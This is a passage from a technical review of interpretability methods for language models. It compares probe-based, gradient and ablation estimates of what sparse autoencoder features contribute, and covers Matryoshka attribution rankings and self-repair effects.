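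The reason the shared set works is less clear. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the set keeps only features that are both active and aligned, but neither list measures activation, and the gradient ranking is almost uncorrelated with activation (0.07).

Ablating the shared features mostly changed answers from "True" to "False". In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed that way and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistency as evidence that the features are causal. However, the intact model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so the ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, which is a much smaller imbalance. Zeroing the features could also produce this imbalance by introducing a constant offset. Replacing each feature with its average would show how much of the effect remains without that offset. The ablation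 also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%.

The advantage of shared features was smaller on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, ablating 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features that ranked high only for the probe.

Ablating more features didn't always flip more answers. Ablating the top 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the output the other way. Aviss's probe showed the same pattern when the number of dimensions rose from 1,000 to 1,500. These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the percentages may not generalize.

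### How far a probe's prediction misses

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used a probe's weight to predict the effect of ablation and tested the prediction. Their probe is a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of the model's answer from the hidden state's component along one feature's direction, at the last token only. The *probe-implied change* $\rho$ is the regression's slope times the average change in that component caused by the ablation.

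They compare $\rho$ with an estimate based on the network's own gradients:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ contains the hidden states at every position after the first, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the ablation makes to them, and $F$ is the log-probability of the answer. The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

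| Term | Source of the difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, the Stein residual | The slope across inputs differs from the average slope at each input | The output jumps between two flat levels |
| $c$, the omitted-variable term | On ordinary inputs, other values vary along with the feature, but the ablation doesn't change them in the same way | A second copy of the feature, or another token position |
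| $e$, the edit-gradient covariance | The size of the ablation and the network's sensitivity vary together | A feature that is active only where the network is sensitive to it |

The omitted-variable term is easiest to see when two dimensions are identical. Let $H = (X, X)$, and suppose the network outputs the second dimension while the probe reads the first. Raising only the first dimension by 1 gives a probe-implied change of 1, but the network's output does not change.

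On ordinary data, this network is indistinguishable from one that outputs the first dimension, so correlations, probe weights and differences between class means are the same for both, although the two respond differently to the intervention. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the network, observations can't determine the effect of a change along a direction in which ordinary inputs never vary. A gradient can, because it measures how the output would respond to a small step in any direction.

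The covariance term matters for features that are rarely active. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest, and the output's slope with respect to the feature is 1 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere. Zeroing the feature lowers the output by 1 on average. Multiplying the average activation, 1, by the average slope, 0.1, gives only 0.1. In the four models that Guo and colleagues tested, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages in 17% to 52% of cases.

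They ran a standard importance test on each task, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers, to select features that appeared to matter. This gave 756 feature-task pairs. They then compared the two predictions for zeroing each feature at every position after the first. They counted anything up to 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability as negligible.

| Number of pairs | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
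|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate negligible | 5 | 55 | 146 | 2 |
| Only the probe-implied change negligible | 17 | 68 | 131 | 1 |
| Opposite signs | 11 | 26 | 74 | 3 |
| Same sign | 13 | 81 | 106 | 17 |
| Total | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |

Of the 548 pairs with a non-negligible gradient estimate, the probe implied a change in the right direction for only 217. Even for those, the implied change was a median of 7.5 to 11 times the gradient estimate, depending on the model.

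The probe reads only the last token, and in 213 of the 548 pairs (39%), the feature was never active there. For these pairs, the probe implied no change, and the whole estimated effect came from positions it doesn't read. Guo and colleagues also summed the absolute sizes of the error terms over all pairs. Unread positions accounted for 37% to 45% of the total in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models. In Llama, the largest share, 47%, came from the omitted-variable term at the last token.

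Letting the probe read more positions only partly solves the problem. Probes that used a feature's average over the whole prompt missed the ablation in at most 2% of pairs, but their predictions still had the wrong sign in 16% to 54%.

The factor of 7.5 to 11 compares two predictions, and gradient estimates are inaccurate where the output curve bends, so Guo and colleagues also ran the ablations. Errors in the table are in standard deviations of the log-probability, and a prediction of no change counts as a wrong sign.

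| Prediction compared with the real ablation | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with the real effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

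The gradient is clearly the better guide and nearly always gets the direction right. In the Gemma models, though, it correlates only modestly with the real effects, so ranking features by gradient could still put them in the wrong order.

For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that ranked first in the importance test raised this to 35.3%. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this changed the hidden states only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it adds no further evidence.

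### Learning a ranking from whole sets

Gradients and single ablations both score components one at a time. *Matryoshka attribution*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, instead learns a ranking by testing sets of many sizes inside the running network. The components can be attention heads, feedforward blocks, single neurons or autoencoder features. Training works as follows:

1. Give every component a score of zero.
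2. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep, and two inputs with different correct answers.
3. Turn each score $s_i$ into a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
4. Run the network on the first input. Replace each component's value with a mixture that has a share $\alpha_i$ of its own value and a share $1-\alpha_i$ of its value on the second input.
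5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the network favours the first input's answer more strongly.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a new $k$ and new inputs.

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k=1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k=2$. Every weight rises with $k$, so a larger set always contains the smaller ones. Varying $k$ during training produces one ranking for all sizes, whereas earlier mask-learning methods needed a new training run for each size.

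The test uses no mixtures. The top $k$ components keep their own values, and all the others take their values from the second input. If $D(k)$ is the resulting logit difference between the two answers and $N$ is the number of components, the score for sufficiency is

$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{D(k)-D(0)}{D(N)-D(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the set reproduces the intact model's logit difference.

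A single ranking may not give the best set of dimensions at every size. In the earlier set cover example, the best single dimension is not part of the best pair, so no ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

On the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the method averaged 5.6 for sets of connections, against 1.95 for the next best entry. The benchmark averages faithfulness over set sizes, so sets that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. The selected sets therefore often favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, probably because they leave out components that work against it. The score is impressive if the goal is to find what supports an answer, but the sets don't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour.

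*Matryoshka attribution* notes that faithfulness can far exceed 1, and adds a second measure called compactness. Compactness is the share of inputs on which the network still favors the right answer when only the selected set is kept, averaged over set sizes with more weight on small sets. The method's lead is much smaller by this measure. For single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients did better than the standard version of the method on seven of eight tasks and tied on the other. When training sampled small values of $k$ more often, the learned ranking did better than integrated gradients on six tasks, tied on one and did worse on one.

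These tests swap in values from another input, which preserves anything the two inputs have in common. A set found by swapping would never need the constant dimension in the earlier offset example, which has the same value on both inputs, but the probe fails when that dimension is zeroed. A set that is sufficient under swapping may therefore fail when zeros replace everything else. As mentioned earlier, gradient methods also did much worse with zeros.

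### Self-repair

A frozen linear probe multiplies the remaining inputs by the same weights after an ablation, but a network's later layers compute new values from the changed hidden state. Most transformer layers also add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so a later layer can put back part of what the ablation removed, an effect researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 after they ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated.

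Suppose the output is $A + B$. Component $A$ normally contributes 1. A later component, $B$, takes $A$ as input and contributes $0.7\,(1-A)$, which is normally 0.

| Ablated | $A$ | $B$ | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| $A$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

$A$ produces the whole output in the intact network, but its ablation score is only 0.3. This score correctly measures how much worse the network does without $A$ but understates what $A$ contributes when nothing is missing. A component with no backup and a contribution of 0.4 would rank above $A$.

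Gradient scores have the same bias. A small reduction in $A$ also makes $B$ respond, so the slope of the output with respect to $A$ is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, and the gradient score is also 0.3.

A low score for a single component doesn't prove that self-repair occurred. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B could substitute for each other, but if each is sufficient on its own, this could happen without any of them changing its output. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can compare the outputs of later components in the intact and ablated runs. In self-repair, at least one later component changes in a way that moves the network's output back towards its original value.

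Ablating $A$ and $B$ together removes the backup and reveals the full drop of 1. Averaging over every combination, as the Shapley value does, gives $A$ a score of 0.65 and $B$ a score of 0.35. Both results correct the impression that neither component matters much, but they don't show which one normally produces the output. The joint drop would also be 1 if $B$ produced the output and $A$ were the backup. $B$'s Shapley score includes output that $B$ produces only after an ablation.

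Joint ablation also requires knowing which components to combine, since a large network has too many subsets to test. If a third component can compensate when both $A$ and $B$ are removed, ablating the pair still gives too small a drop. A large joint drop may also be partly due to distribution shift.

When Guo and colleagues zeroed all the features selected for a task at once, however, interactions between features accounted for most of the gradient's prediction error only in Gemma-2-9B. Those features all belong to one layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether components in later layers can compensate for their removal.

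Another correction is to ablate $A$ while holding $B$ at its value from the intact run, which is 0. The output then falls by 1, the direct contribution of $A$. This doesn't require ablating $B$, and it can be applied to all later components at once. But the held components can't respond to the ablation as they normally would, so the result can't be used to predict what would happen if someone removed $A$.
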